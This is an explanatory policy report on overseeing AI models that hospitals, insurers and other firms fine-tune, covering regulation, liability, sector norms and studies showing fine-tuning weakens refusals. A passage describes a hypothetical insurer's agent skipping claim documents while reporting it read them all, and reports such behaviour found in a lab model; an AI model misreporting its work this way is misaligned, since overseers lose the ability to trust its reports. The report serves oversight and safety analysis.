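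The test proposed for the later stage would apply only if the base model already falls under the rules for upstream developers. A downstream developer would then have duties if it knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly, or if it had other reasons to think that its change created an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the upstream developer, a large gain in ability on tasks from a high-risk field, or heavy use of compute. The downstream developer would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had reduced the risk, for example by confining the model to a restricted setting.

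They suggest that a compute threshold could start very high, perhaps at 10% of the one that brings upstream developers under the rules. If lawmakers used 10% of the EU's threshold of 10²³ operations, the limit would be 10²², and the insurer in the earlier example would fall just under it at 7.6 × 10²¹. If they used 10% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the limit would be about 130 times the insurer's compute.

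This test would probably miss the insurer's unfair claims model, because the insurer never meant to alter the safeguards and nobody warned it of a risk. Like Hacker and Holweg's scan, the test relies on organisations to judge themselves, and one that never tests its model can truthfully say it had no "reasons to believe" there was a risk. The test is better suited to its original purpose of stopping downstream developers from undoing the protections that frontier rules require. For in-house models, a basic duty to test the model would have to come first and apply to everyone who changes the weights.

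### Comparisons with medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues describe how other industries have long dealt with companies that alter someone else's product. A company that makes a generic drug has to show regulators that the drug is equivalent to the original, including in its active ingredient, dosage form and strength. In the EU and UK, a manufacturer that changes an approved drug only has to notify the authorities of a minor change but needs approval for a major one. By analogy, a downstream developer might have to show that its version meets the same safety benchmarks as the base model.

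The analogy with generic drugs doesn't fit most in-house models well, because a generic drug's maker wants to copy the original, while a hospital fine-tunes a model to make it behave differently. A hospital could compare its version with the base model to show that it still refused to help with weapons, but it couldn't use that comparison to check whether the new advice on drug doses was right.

Aviation is a closer comparison. An aircraft design needs a type certificate before airlines can use it commercially. If another company wants to add winglets to save fuel, it needs a supplemental type certificate, and must show that the new part works and how it affects the whole aircraft. Small changes get lighter treatment, and a very extensive one can require a new type certificate. A hospital adapting a base model is in a similar position, since it changes one thing and has to find out what else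 changed. But the aviation system depends on the original certificate, which records what the aircraft could safely do before the modification. No regulator certifies base models in this way, so the hospital would have to establish much of that baseline itself.

The rules on chemicals and food put more of the work on the supplier. In the EU, a company that sells certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives must check that the buyer has a legitimate purpose and report suspicious transactions. US makers of food additives must tell food producers how to use them safely. A lab that sells access to its model could check customers, report suspicious activity and provide safety instructions. A developer that publishes weights can still provide instructions, but it can't check who gets the model if anyone may download the weights and pass them on.

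EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and whom it supplied in turn, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. The developer of an open-weight model can't keep a record of everyone it supplies, but a hospital can easily record the exact version of the base model it used and every change it made. If someone later discovered a fault in the base model, a regulator could use these records to find the affected hospitals without needing anything from the developer.

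### A game with two developers

Another problem with all these arrangements is that a duty on one company can change what the other does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study this with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others will do. In their game, a generalist, G, builds the base model and a specialist, D, adapts it.

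G moves first and brings the product's safety from zero to a level b0. D sees this and raises it to b1, or leaves it where it is. Safety here stands for everything the players do to make harm less likely or less severe. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety, G gets a share s of that revenue, and D gets the rest. The cost of safety rises with the square of the amount that each player adds, so the payoffs are:

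- U_G = s·r·b1 − c0·b0²
- U_D = (1 − s)·r·b1 − c1·(b1 − b0)²

c0 and c1 determine how much safety costs each player. Either player can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. A regulation sets a minimum level of safety for G's product, D's product or both.

With s = 0.5, r = 2, c0 = c1 = 0.5 and a fixed share, D's payoff without any rule is b1 − 0.5 × (b1 − b0)². Each extra unit of safety earns D 1, and the marginal cost reaches 1 once D has added one unit, so D stops there. G knows in advance that b1 will be b0 + 1, so its own payoff is b0 + 1 − 0.5 × b0², which is highest at b0 = 1. The final safety is 2, and each player earns 1.5.

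Suppose a regulator sets a floor of 1.6 for D alone. This makes the final product less safe, even though it already reaches 2 without the rule. If G invests nothing, D has to bring the product from 0 to 1.6 by itself. That costs D 1.28 and leaves it with 0.32, which is still better than walking away. G then earns 1.6 without spending anything, compared with 1.5 if it carries on as before, so it prefers to invest nothing. G's contribution falls by 1 while D's rises by only 0.6, which lowers the product's safety from 2 to 1.6.

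| Rule | G's safety (b0) | Final safety (b1) | G's payoff | D's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Floor of 1.6 on D | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| Floors of 1 on G and 1.6 on D | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Floor of 2.5 on D | 0.26 | 2.5 | 2.47 | 0 |
| Floors of 1.2 on G and 2.4 on D | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.68 | 1.68 |

Laufer uses restaurants to illustrate the effect in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* If the law requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers, the suppliers may relax their own checks.

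### Why weak floors backfire and strong ones need not

Without a rule, each unit of safety that G adds ends up in the final product, because D always adds one more unit on top. With a safety floor, D may stop exactly at the floor, and then a unit from G saves D money but adds nothing to the revenue they share. G can therefore either ignore the floor and earn 1.5, or invest nothing and earn an amount equal to the floor. With these numbers, floors below 1.5 change nothing, and floors between 1.5 and 2 reduce safety because G invests nothing and D only meets the floor.

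A floor above 2 can't make the product less safe as long as D complies, because D has to exceed the old level. But G can still invest less than it did before the rule. At a floor of 2.5, D would lose money if it had to meet the floor alone, so G invests just enough to keep D from walking away, which is 0.26, about a quarter of its earlier investment. Safety rises to 2.5, but D only breaks even and G takes all the profit. With a floor above 8, at least one player would lose money whatever they did, so nobody would build the product.

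Adding a floor of 1 for the base-model developer (G) to the weak floor for the adapting organisation (D) brings safety back to 2. A floor of about 0.45 for G would be enough. At that level, G's payoff from doing the minimum falls from 1.6 to about 1.5, so it might as well go back to investing 1.

Well-chosen floors on both players can also make both richer, as in the last row of the table. Each would like the other to invest more, but neither can trust a promise to do so, because D would save money by breaking it at the last step. A rule makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

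In *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, the version published in PNAS in July, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026) concentrate on a game in which the players invest in performance as well as safety. They prove that whenever costs are quadratic and the players would invest in both without a rule, some weak safety floor backfires. Letting the players bargain over their shares didn't prevent this. In simulations of nearly 50,000 games, however, weak floors backfired only in a narrow range and reduced safety modestly, while a wider range of rules left both players better off. The results show that backfiring is possible, but the paper has no data on how often it happens among real companies.

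### How well the game fits in-house models

The game fits some arrangements much better than others, and the most important difference is whether the incumbent pays the upstream developer. With the costs and revenue above, if G's share of the revenue, s, is at most one half, the harmful floors run from 2 − s to 2. A badly chosen floor can cut safety by up to a quarter if G gets half the revenue, but by at most 5% if G gets a tenth, when the harmful floors run only from 1.9 to 2.

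A hospital that downloads free weights shares no revenue, so s is zero and the range disappears. In the game, G would then have no reason to invest in safety. D would bring the product's safety to 2 by itself, so a weak floor would change nothing. A strong floor would raise safety, but D would give up if the floor were above 4. Real developers of open models put some work into safety, perhaps to protect their reputation or because they also sell a hosted version. Once they have published the weights, a new rule for hospitals can't undo that work and could only affect what they put into the next model.

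The game is a better fit for a hospital that rents a model or fine-tunes one through the provider's service, because the provider earns money from that hospital. But the provider also has many other customers. In the PNAS illustration, all three specialists face the same floor. If only hospitals faced one, the provider would still want a safe base model for its bank and law-firm customers, and hospitals would benefit from it too.

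In the game, safety is a single number, and the adapting organisation (D) can replace whatever the base-model developer (G) leaves out. In practice, the two often do different kinds of safety work. A hospital can't go back and filter the base model's training data, so it could not meet a safety floor that required this. The base-model developer never did anything to make an insurer's claims decisions fair, so it has no effort to withdraw if a regulator tells the insurer to check them. Free-riding is most likely where the work overlaps, such as general tests for harmful answers that either party could run.

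Laufer and colleagues also assume that companies obey the floor. With a floor of 1.6 on D alone, D earns 0.32 by complying. If it cheats and adds only the one unit it would choose for itself, it earns 0.5. If G was counting on D to comply, safety then falls to 1, half its level without a rule. A floor of 2.5 gives D more reason to cheat, because it earns nothing by complying and about 0.76 by cheating. A strong floor therefore works only if it is enforced, which is harder for thousands of in-house models than for a few labs.

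The revenue assumption is doubtful as well. In the game, both players earn more when the product is safer, which might happen if customers could compare products. But an insurer's policyholders rarely see its claims model, and a model that wrongly refuses claims may save the insurer money. A regulator's minimum standard might then be the insurer's only reason to invest in fairness.

These points are a good reason to place safety duties on both the hospitals that rent models and the labs that supply them, but they don't justify leaving incumbents with downloaded models unregulated.

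### Contracts and documentation

The two organisations can settle some of the division by contract, without a new law. The contract can specify which modifications the provider prohibits, what it must disclose about the model, how much notice it must give before replacing a version, and who tells whom about an incident. It can also include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. A large hospital group or a ministry may be able to negotiate these terms, but a small clinic will usually have to accept the standard ones. Williams and colleagues note that upstream developers already use their terms to disclaim liability for what others do to their models.

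The licence is the only agreement between a developer and an organisation that downloads its model. Partnership on AI suggests that developers publish licences that ban harmful uses, but acknowledges that such licences may be hard to enforce. A developer that doesn't know an insurer has its model can't check whether the insurer is following the terms. Under open-weight licences, developers also commonly supply the model "as is", so the insurer has no promise that it works.

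Developers can still use documentation to reach people they have never met. Williams and colleagues propose guidance under which upstream developers would label versions clearly, recommend tests for modified models and say which changes are likely to increase risk. Hospitals and insurers would choose only base models that come with documentation and a way to report incidents, and would update the documentation after each change. Developers can also publish tools, such as Meta's Llama Guard, a free model that helps to filter risky content in applications that others build.

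An insurer could adopt that policy now. Its regulator could encourage it by asking, at the next examination, for the upstream documents and a list of what the insurer changed. This takes little extra work, since the insurer only adds to existing documents. But the developer can only describe what it tested, so its documents may cover cyberattacks very well and still contain nothing useful about insurance claims.

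### Controls in hosted fine-tuning

A provider that fine-tunes models for its customers has more power than one that publishes documents. It can check who its customers are, inspect their training examples, limit how much training it allows, test the result and cut customers off. Williams and colleagues suggest, for instance, that the law could make providers block fine-tuning above 10% of the original training compute, or carry out extra checks before allowing it. The insurer's run used about 0.12%, so such a limit would only affect far larger projects.

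Scanning the examples is more promising but far from reliable, as the GPT-4 study showed. It can also flag honest customers' data. A hospital's notes on infections or poisoning may look like the biological or chemical data that a provider wants to keep out, and it may be impossible to draw a clear line between the two.

The provider is also unlikely to notice the faults that matter most in an in-house model. An insurer's ten thousand past claims decisions, for example, look like ordinary business records. The provider could spot unfair refusals among them only if it knew which refusals were justified, and the insurer may not know that itself. Hosted controls help against misuse and obvious damage to safeguards, but the customer remains responsible for fairness and clinical accuracy.

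Companies that run open-weight models for others, such as Fireworks, could apply some of the same controls. Partnership on AI notes that a host running the model on its own platform can monitor use much as an application developer can. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends that policymakers look for constraints across the wider ecosystem when they govern general-purpose AI. If an insurer runs Kimi through a host, that host may be the only outside company that could stop the model.

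### Liability after harm

A patient harmed by a hospital's fine-tuned model will probably sue the hospital, because they dealt with it directly. The hospital may also be easier to hold liable than the base model's developer. Tort liability generally depends on whether someone took reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm, and Williams and colleagues argue that the risks of a modification may be easier to foresee when it serves one field. A hospital that trains a model to suggest drug doses would struggle to argue that a dosing error was unforeseeable, though the developer of a general-purpose model might argue this more successfully.

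A contract between the hospital and the provider can decide which of them ultimately pays, but it doesn't usually limit what the patient can claim. Even voluntary official guidance could matter, because a court may use it to judge what reasonable care would have been. The patient may struggle to get evidence, because the hospital holds the model, the training records and the logs, and a comparison with the base model might be the only way to show which organisation introduced the fault. Williams and colleagues mention that lawmakers could presume a developer responsible unless it showed otherwise, or write new tort rules for the whole chain of AI developers.

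The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have to put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Courts can presume a defect, or its link to the harm, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive also treats a company as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. A hospital that fine-tuned a downloaded model might count as a manufacturer under this rule, though courts have yet to decide such a case. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which could protect some upstream developers and leave the hospital as the only manufacturer to sue.

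The directive covers injuries, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A customer whose insurer wrongly refused a claim would normally have to sue under the insurance policy instead. The customer would need to prove only that the claim was valid, not anything about the model, and could win without anyone finding out that the same model had refused hundreds of other claims.

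## Setting safety norms inside hospitals, insurers, logistics firms and governments

Courts and regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, and even then an insurer that loses a case over one refused claim can keep using the model behind the refusal. The safety of an in-house model therefore depends a good deal on what its builders treat as normal practice, such as testing it before use or giving someone the power to stop a launch. Frontier labs have developed norms of this kind since 2023, mostly in public. Hospitals, insurers and transport firms have much older norms for treatments, policies and vehicles.

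### How norms spread among frontier labs

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the labs' safety frameworks tie safeguards to dangerous capabilities, using what the writer Holden Karnofsky calls "if-then commitments". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development.

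Labs could copy each other because the documents were public, and staff who moved between labs brought ideas with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on aligning very capable models, joined Anthropic in 2024. Outsiders add pressure by comparing companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, grades the labs on safety. In late 2025, five leading companies answered its survey for the first time (Cumming, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025). In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with only a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

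The EU's voluntary Code of Practice turns some of these habits into a way of complying with the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Laws that were about to apply therefore probably prompted some of the voluntary progress.

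The norms are weaker than you might expect from the number of documents. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024, using 30 yes-or-no items and public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, although a company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose it would score zero.

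*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall could be fixed without solving new technical problems. Labs often wrote that they "may consider" a step or would take it "as appropriate", which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether they have kept their commitments.

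Labs can also withdraw their promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* notes that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Anthropic cited collective action problems, meaning roughly that a lab that stops alone loses ground to rivals that continue. By July, Axios reported, reviewers for the index were saying that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped similar commitments. Yet OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two months later, so neither making nor weakening a written promise reliably predicts what a lab will do.

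Few of these pressures reach a hospital or insurer. Its AI policy is usually an internal document, so outsiders can't copy or grade it. The EU Code is irrelevant to nearly all builders below the one-third compute threshold. Journalists may investigate a model that has hurt patients, but they are unlikely to compare the policies of several hundred hospitals. METR's *Published company policies* includes an example "AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI" that a smaller builder could adapt, though METR offers it as an illustration, not a recommendation. Staff who move between hospitals take their habits with them, but most are clinicians whose habits come from medicine.

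### The norms that incumbents already have

Doctors expect evidence before they change how they treat patients. A careful hospital first runs a new model without showing staff its predictions, and compares those predictions with what happened to the patients. It might then let one ward use the model before the others. If the project counts as research on patients, an ethics board normally reviews the plan. But hospitals often class a new tool as quality improvement, and then the board may never see it.

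Insurers use actuaries to estimate risks and set prices. In the United States, actuaries have had to follow a professional standard on modelling (ASOP 56) since 2020. An actuary who builds, changes or relies on a model has to check that it suits its purpose, understand its weaknesses and disclose important limits. If someone else built the model, the actuary should make a reasonable attempt to understand it. Actuaries can face professional discipline for ignoring the standard, but it doesn't cover anyone else. A data scientist who fine-tunes a claims model usually doesn't belong to a comparable profession, and the insurer might not ask an actuary to review the result.

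Banks and insurers also divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence". For a claims model, it would work like this:

1. The claims department uses the model and answers for its decisions. Its managers watch for odd refusals and correct them.
2. A separate risk team sets the rules for testing, examines the model before launch and can object to it. Its staff shouldn't depend on the claims department for their bonuses.
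3. Internal auditors check whether the other two did what they were supposed to do. They report to the board, so neither department can bury their findings.

The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* recommends the same arrangement for hospitals, with auditors verifying what the risk team reports. Incumbents that already do this are ahead of most frontier labs. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail. Jonas Schuett has argued that labs need internal audit because the high cost of pausing gives them a strong incentive to comply superficially. The three lines can also fail if nobody in the second or third line understands fine-tuning, because they can then only confirm that the claims department filled in its forms.

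Transport engineers set safety requirements by hazard instead of by department. Under ISO 26262, a standard for electronics in road vehicles, they rate each possible malfunction for severity (S, from 1 to 3), how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could cause harm (E, from 1 to 4) and how hard it would be for people to avoid that harm (C, from 1 to 3). In effect they add the three numbers. A total of 7 puts the hazard in class A, 8 in B, 9 in C and 10 in D, which requires the strictest engineering. Hazards that total less than 7 need only ordinary quality control. A truck that might brake hard for no reason on a motorway could score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If drivers could easily override the brakes, C would drop to 1 and the hazard to class B. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading a shadow, which is much closer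 to how AI models fail.

A logistics firm that builds driving software can use all of this. But the method counts injuries from vehicles, so it would give no rating to the model in the earlier example that sends scarce medicines to large pharmacy chains. The distributor could still apply the thinking behind the method by asking how bad a missed delivery might be, how often shortages happen and whether a pharmacist could get the medicine elsewhere.

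Some governments use a similar scale for their own decisions. Canadian federal departments must answer a standard questionnaire before automating all or part of an administrative decision, and must publish the results. The answers place the system in one of four levels, with more outside review and human involvement required at higher levels. Most governments rely more on general practices such as keeping records and giving reasons, which a department can neglect if it sees a model as just office software.

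### Comparing the documents

In the documents compared here, sector norms mostly cover accuracy, bias and privacy, while frontier frameworks mostly cover dangerous capabilities, deception and loss of control. The table compares METR's descriptions of the frontier frameworks with the hospital guidance in Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* and with the insurance commissioners' 2023 model bulletin. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals, and CHAI, the Coalition for Health AI, is a clinician-founded group of health systems, companies and others.

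| Item | Frontier safety framework | Hospital AI committee | Insurer's AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harms | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI that speeds up AI research | Clinical errors, bias, privacy breaches | Decisions that break insurance law, such as unfair discrimination |
| Deception and loss of control | In some frameworks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Who is responsible | Often unclear | A named person with technical expertise; regular reports to the board | Senior managers who answer to the board |
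| Testing | Attempts to draw out everything the model can do | Tests on local data, bias checks, monitoring after launch | Validation, bias checks, monitoring for drift |
| When to stop | At a capability threshold, in most frameworks | No threshold | No threshold |
| What to protect from theft | Model weights | Patient data | Customers' private data |
| Independent check | Outside testers at some labs; little internal audit | Voluntary reports of incidents to an outside body | Internal audit; state examinations |
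| Telling the people affected | No | Patients, "when appropriate" | Customers |

The division is less neat than expected. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outputs, and NVIDIA's covers large-scale unlawful discrimination. Only three of the twelve frameworks, from Google DeepMind, Naver and xAI, named misalignment or loss of control as a risk they cover, though others included related risks such as models that replicate themselves. Some labs have revised their frameworks since METR compared them.

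The hospital guidance doesn't cover models that deceive their users or exceed their authority. It also omits weapons, but this matters less for most in-house models, because fine-tuning on insurance claims is unlikely to add knowledge of pathogens. Deception is a greater concern, especially in agents. An insurer's agent could skip some of the documents in a claim, report that it read them all, and still do well on an accuracy test if the skipped documents rarely change the outcome. OpenAI looked for this sort of behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra and reportedly found it. A hospital committee that worked only from the guidance would have no particular reason to look for it.

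A committee or insurer could close most of this gap by also asking whether the adapted model still refuses what the base model refused, what it can do without a person's approval, and whether its account of its work matches the logs. Labs could in turn benefit from copying the insurers' internal audit.

### Guidance and certificates that could reach many builders

An overseer can't negotiate a framework with each of several hundred builders, so norms that many can adopt at once are attractive. US hospitals have the most developed set. Joint Commission and CHAI published guidance in September 2025 with seven elements: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, monitoring, voluntary incident reporting, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should check tools that affect clinical decisions more often than those that only help with paperwork. The governance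 element covers both tools that hospitals buy and tools they develop themselves. But Joint Commission and CHAI state that they don't intend to direct how anyone develops AI tools, so a hospital that fine-tunes a model gets advice about using it but almost none about training it.

On 27 May 2026, CHAI followed up with eight playbooks that set out baseline controls and examples. More than 100 healthcare organisations helped write them, according to CHAI (2026). In June the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals and health systems. It covers how an organisation manages AI but doesn't validate individual tools, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains.

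Two Joint Commission executives told Healthcare Dive that the requirements include keeping some kind of registry of the AI products a hospital uses and tracking changes to them. If these registries included the base model behind each in-house tool, they would supply much of the list that overseers lack. The executives had considered prescribing who should sit on the governance body, but decided against it because a small hospital's chief operating officer may also do maintenance and draw blood. Hospitals also decide which tools need review. One of the executives, William Walders, was asked about AI in laundry machines and thought hospitals could safely leave them out.

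The Joint Commission (2025) said that its partnership with CHAI would promote good practice in more than 80% of US healthcare organisations and programmes, though that figure describes the potential audience. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced in late July that it was the first network in the country to earn the certificate. It passed within two months of the launch, so it almost certainly had most of the required arrangements already. The certificate gave outsiders some assurance about those arrangements but probably changed little inside the network.

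The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation programme that examines how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to Jeffries (2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*).

Two more general instruments apply in any sector. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI lists twelve risks, including information about weapons and problems with components from other suppliers, so it covers some of what the sector documents omit. The law firm Baker Donelson notes in *AI Governance in Health Care* that the hospital guidance builds on the NIST framework, and the insurance commissioners' bulletin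 lets insurers base their programmes on it. If NIST added a check on agents that misreport their work, it could influence hospitals, insurers and quite a few government agencies.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, goes further because an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The organisation must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct what it finds. Net Health (2026), which sells software to healthcare providers, announced its certificate in June. The standard covers the management system and doesn't set a threshold that any model must meet. An organisation also chooses which activities to include, so a buyer or regulator should check that the certificate covers the model in question. An insurer could hold a valid certificate that covers its customer-service AI but not its claims model.

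### What the survey of 233 health systems found

The best figures on uptake predate most of these instruments. In the second quarter of 2025, the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) and the research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed 233 US health systems. According to HFMA's *Health system adoption of AI outpaces internal governance and strategy* (2025), 88% used AI but only 18% had a mature governance structure and a fully formed strategy. Nearly 70% of finance chiefs said they had some governance structure, up from 40% a year earlier.

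The definition of "mature" was looser than the word implies. According to HFMA (2025), a system qualified if it had a later-stage governance structure and a strategy that was complete or still "evolving". Another 38% had a comprehensive strategy but no established governance structure, which suggests that many systems planned how to use AI before settling who had the authority to stop it.

The 18% amounts to about 42 health systems. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* reports that three-quarters of them, or around 31, had annual patient revenue above $1 billion. That is mildly encouraging for the oversight of in-house models, because large systems are also the most likely to build them. But the respondents were HFMA members and may not represent the country, and a finance chief may not know whether a committee has ever rejected a model.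 The published results also don't separate systems that build models from those that buy them.

Money is a problem even for the best-prepared systems. Only half of the mature systems said they had enough resources to implement AI, and more than 80% of all respondents said they didn't. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026) notes that nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and that the Joint Commission guidance "may be aspirational" for many of them.

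### Will more builders mean weaker norms?

One reason to expect weaker norms in these organizations is that they get less attention. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading labs, had the six highest scores, and early signatories generally did better than late ones. If companies keep promises mainly when rivals and experts are watching, a logistics firm with an unannounced model has little reason to keep its own. The evidence is mixed, however. Apple is well known but came last, perhaps because it signed only five months before Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence.

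Expertise is scarce too, and a hospital that lacks the staff to install AI tools is unlikely to employ someone who studies deceptive models. Standards for a large and varied group also tend to be limited to what the least capable members can manage. The Joint Commission had good reasons to write requirements that a rural clinic could meet, but those requirements are too weak for a twenty-hospital system that trains its own model. A separate module for organisations that change a model's weights would address this without burdening the clinic.

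But incumbents have more to lose than labs do in some respects. Doctors and hospitals need licences, and insurers can lose theirs. Hospitals also need accreditation to bill insurers, according to Palmieri and colleagues. When they wrote, the Joint Commission hadn't made the AI guidance part of accreditation, and the new certificate is voluntary. They expect the guidance to affect liability in the meantime, since a doctor might use it to argue that the hospital, not the doctor, was responsible for checking a tool.

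Liability can also encourage organizations to write vague safety policies. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own safety framework, which gives the developer a reason to promise little. A hospital's lawyers may prefer a policy that says to monitor tools "as appropriate" over one that requires monthly tests, because a patient's lawyer could show that the hospital had missed a month.

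Incumbents usually lose less by waiting than AI developers do, and this may be their biggest advantage. Anthropic gave up its pause commitment because its rivals might not pause. A hospital that delays a sepsis model by three months can keep using its existing methods, and the hospital across town gains very little. An insurer faces more competition, but it too can go back to having people assess claims.

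Narrower uses also help. A model that only sorts claims can cause harm in fewer ways than one that millions of people use for all kinds of tasks, and its mistakes are easier to define. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals hesitant to adopt fully autonomous AI* reports a survey in which health leaders said they considered unsupervised AI risky in high-stakes care, although a company that sells AI-related services to hospitals released the results. But a use stays narrow only if the organisation keeps it narrow, because a fine-tuned general-purpose model can still do most of what the base model could, and staff may find other jobs for it.

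Incumbents probably have the stronger norms where a mistake visibly injures someone, because professional duties and liability both apply. Their norms are likely to be weaker for unfair claims decisions, which are hard to detect and may save the insurer money, and for AI agents that exceed their instructions, a problem the older professions never had to consider.

### Telling conduct from paper

The most convincing sign that a norm works is that someone has given something up to follow it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is an example. An overseer of a hospital could ask how many models its committee has rejected, delayed or withdrawn, and read the minutes for a few of them. If the committee has approved all forty proposals it received, it is more likely that its approval is a formality or that staff don't send it the doubtful ones than that all forty were good.

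Examiners can learn more from staff who use the models than from executives. Healthcare Dive notes that many providers say they don't know their organisation's AI policies. An examiner could ask ten claims handlers what they do when the model seems wrong, then compare their answers with the written procedure and with how often they overrode the model. This works only if the procedure is specific enough. The hospital guidance relies heavily on phrases such as "when possible", the same weakness that Stelling and colleagues found in the labs' frameworks.

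Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether a certificate improves conduct, because careful organisations are the most likely to apply. Suppose 60% of models at certified hospitals got a yearly bias check before the scheme and 80% did afterwards, while at similar uncertified hospitals the share rose from 50% to 65%. The certified hospitals improved by 20 points, but 15 of those might have come without the certificate, which leaves 5 as its estimated effect. The radiology pilot would be a good place to try this if the college collected the same data from facilities still waiting to join. Researchers should also count missed diagnoses and wrongly refused claims, since a hospital can double its bias checks without changing a model.

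## Testing a model after fine-tuning

An organisation that downloads a model can usually read the results of its developer's safety tests, but those tests covered the released weights, which fine-tuning changes. Frontier labs and their outside testers can concentrate on a few versions a year. A hospital that retrains its model every three months creates four new versions a year, none of which the original developer or its outside testers have tested.

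### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Testing after fine-tuning matters even when the training data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public collections of ordinary questions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 5. After one pass through a collection called Alpaca, the share of answers with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Another collection, Dolly, also raised the share for both models. Some categories, including fraud and malware, got worse more consistently than others, so an insurer that looked only at the average could miss a decline in the category it cared about most.

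In the Stanford policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) said providers should warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning. They gave the example of a company that adapts a model for schoolchildren without realising that it has weakened the model's refusals. One remedy was to rerun the base model's safety measures after fine-tuning, but most companies kept those measures private. They considered no existing remedy foolproof.

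### Medical, legal and financial models

Alpaca is general chat data, and both of those models are now old. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) is closer to what incumbents do. Paramkusham trained three small models on public healthcare, legal and financial data in 216 runs. TinyLlama refused nothing before fine-tuning, so its refusals could not fall. For the other two, Google's Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the share of 200 harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma changed most, going from 1.5% to 11.8% after training on medical questions, while legal training changed the rate by less than two points in both models. Gemma's score on a test of common misconceptions also fell by 10–13% after medical or financial training, while Llama's improved slightly after legal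 or financial training.

Larger models can also become less safe after medical fine-tuning. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests models in Japanese medical conversations in which the user keeps pressing for unsafe help. The safety score fell from 5.60 for Qwen3-8B to 4.50 for a medical model fine-tuned from it. At 32 billion parameters, the score fell further, from 6.40 to 4.85. Medical fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety, though. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from it, but UltraMedical became safer than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

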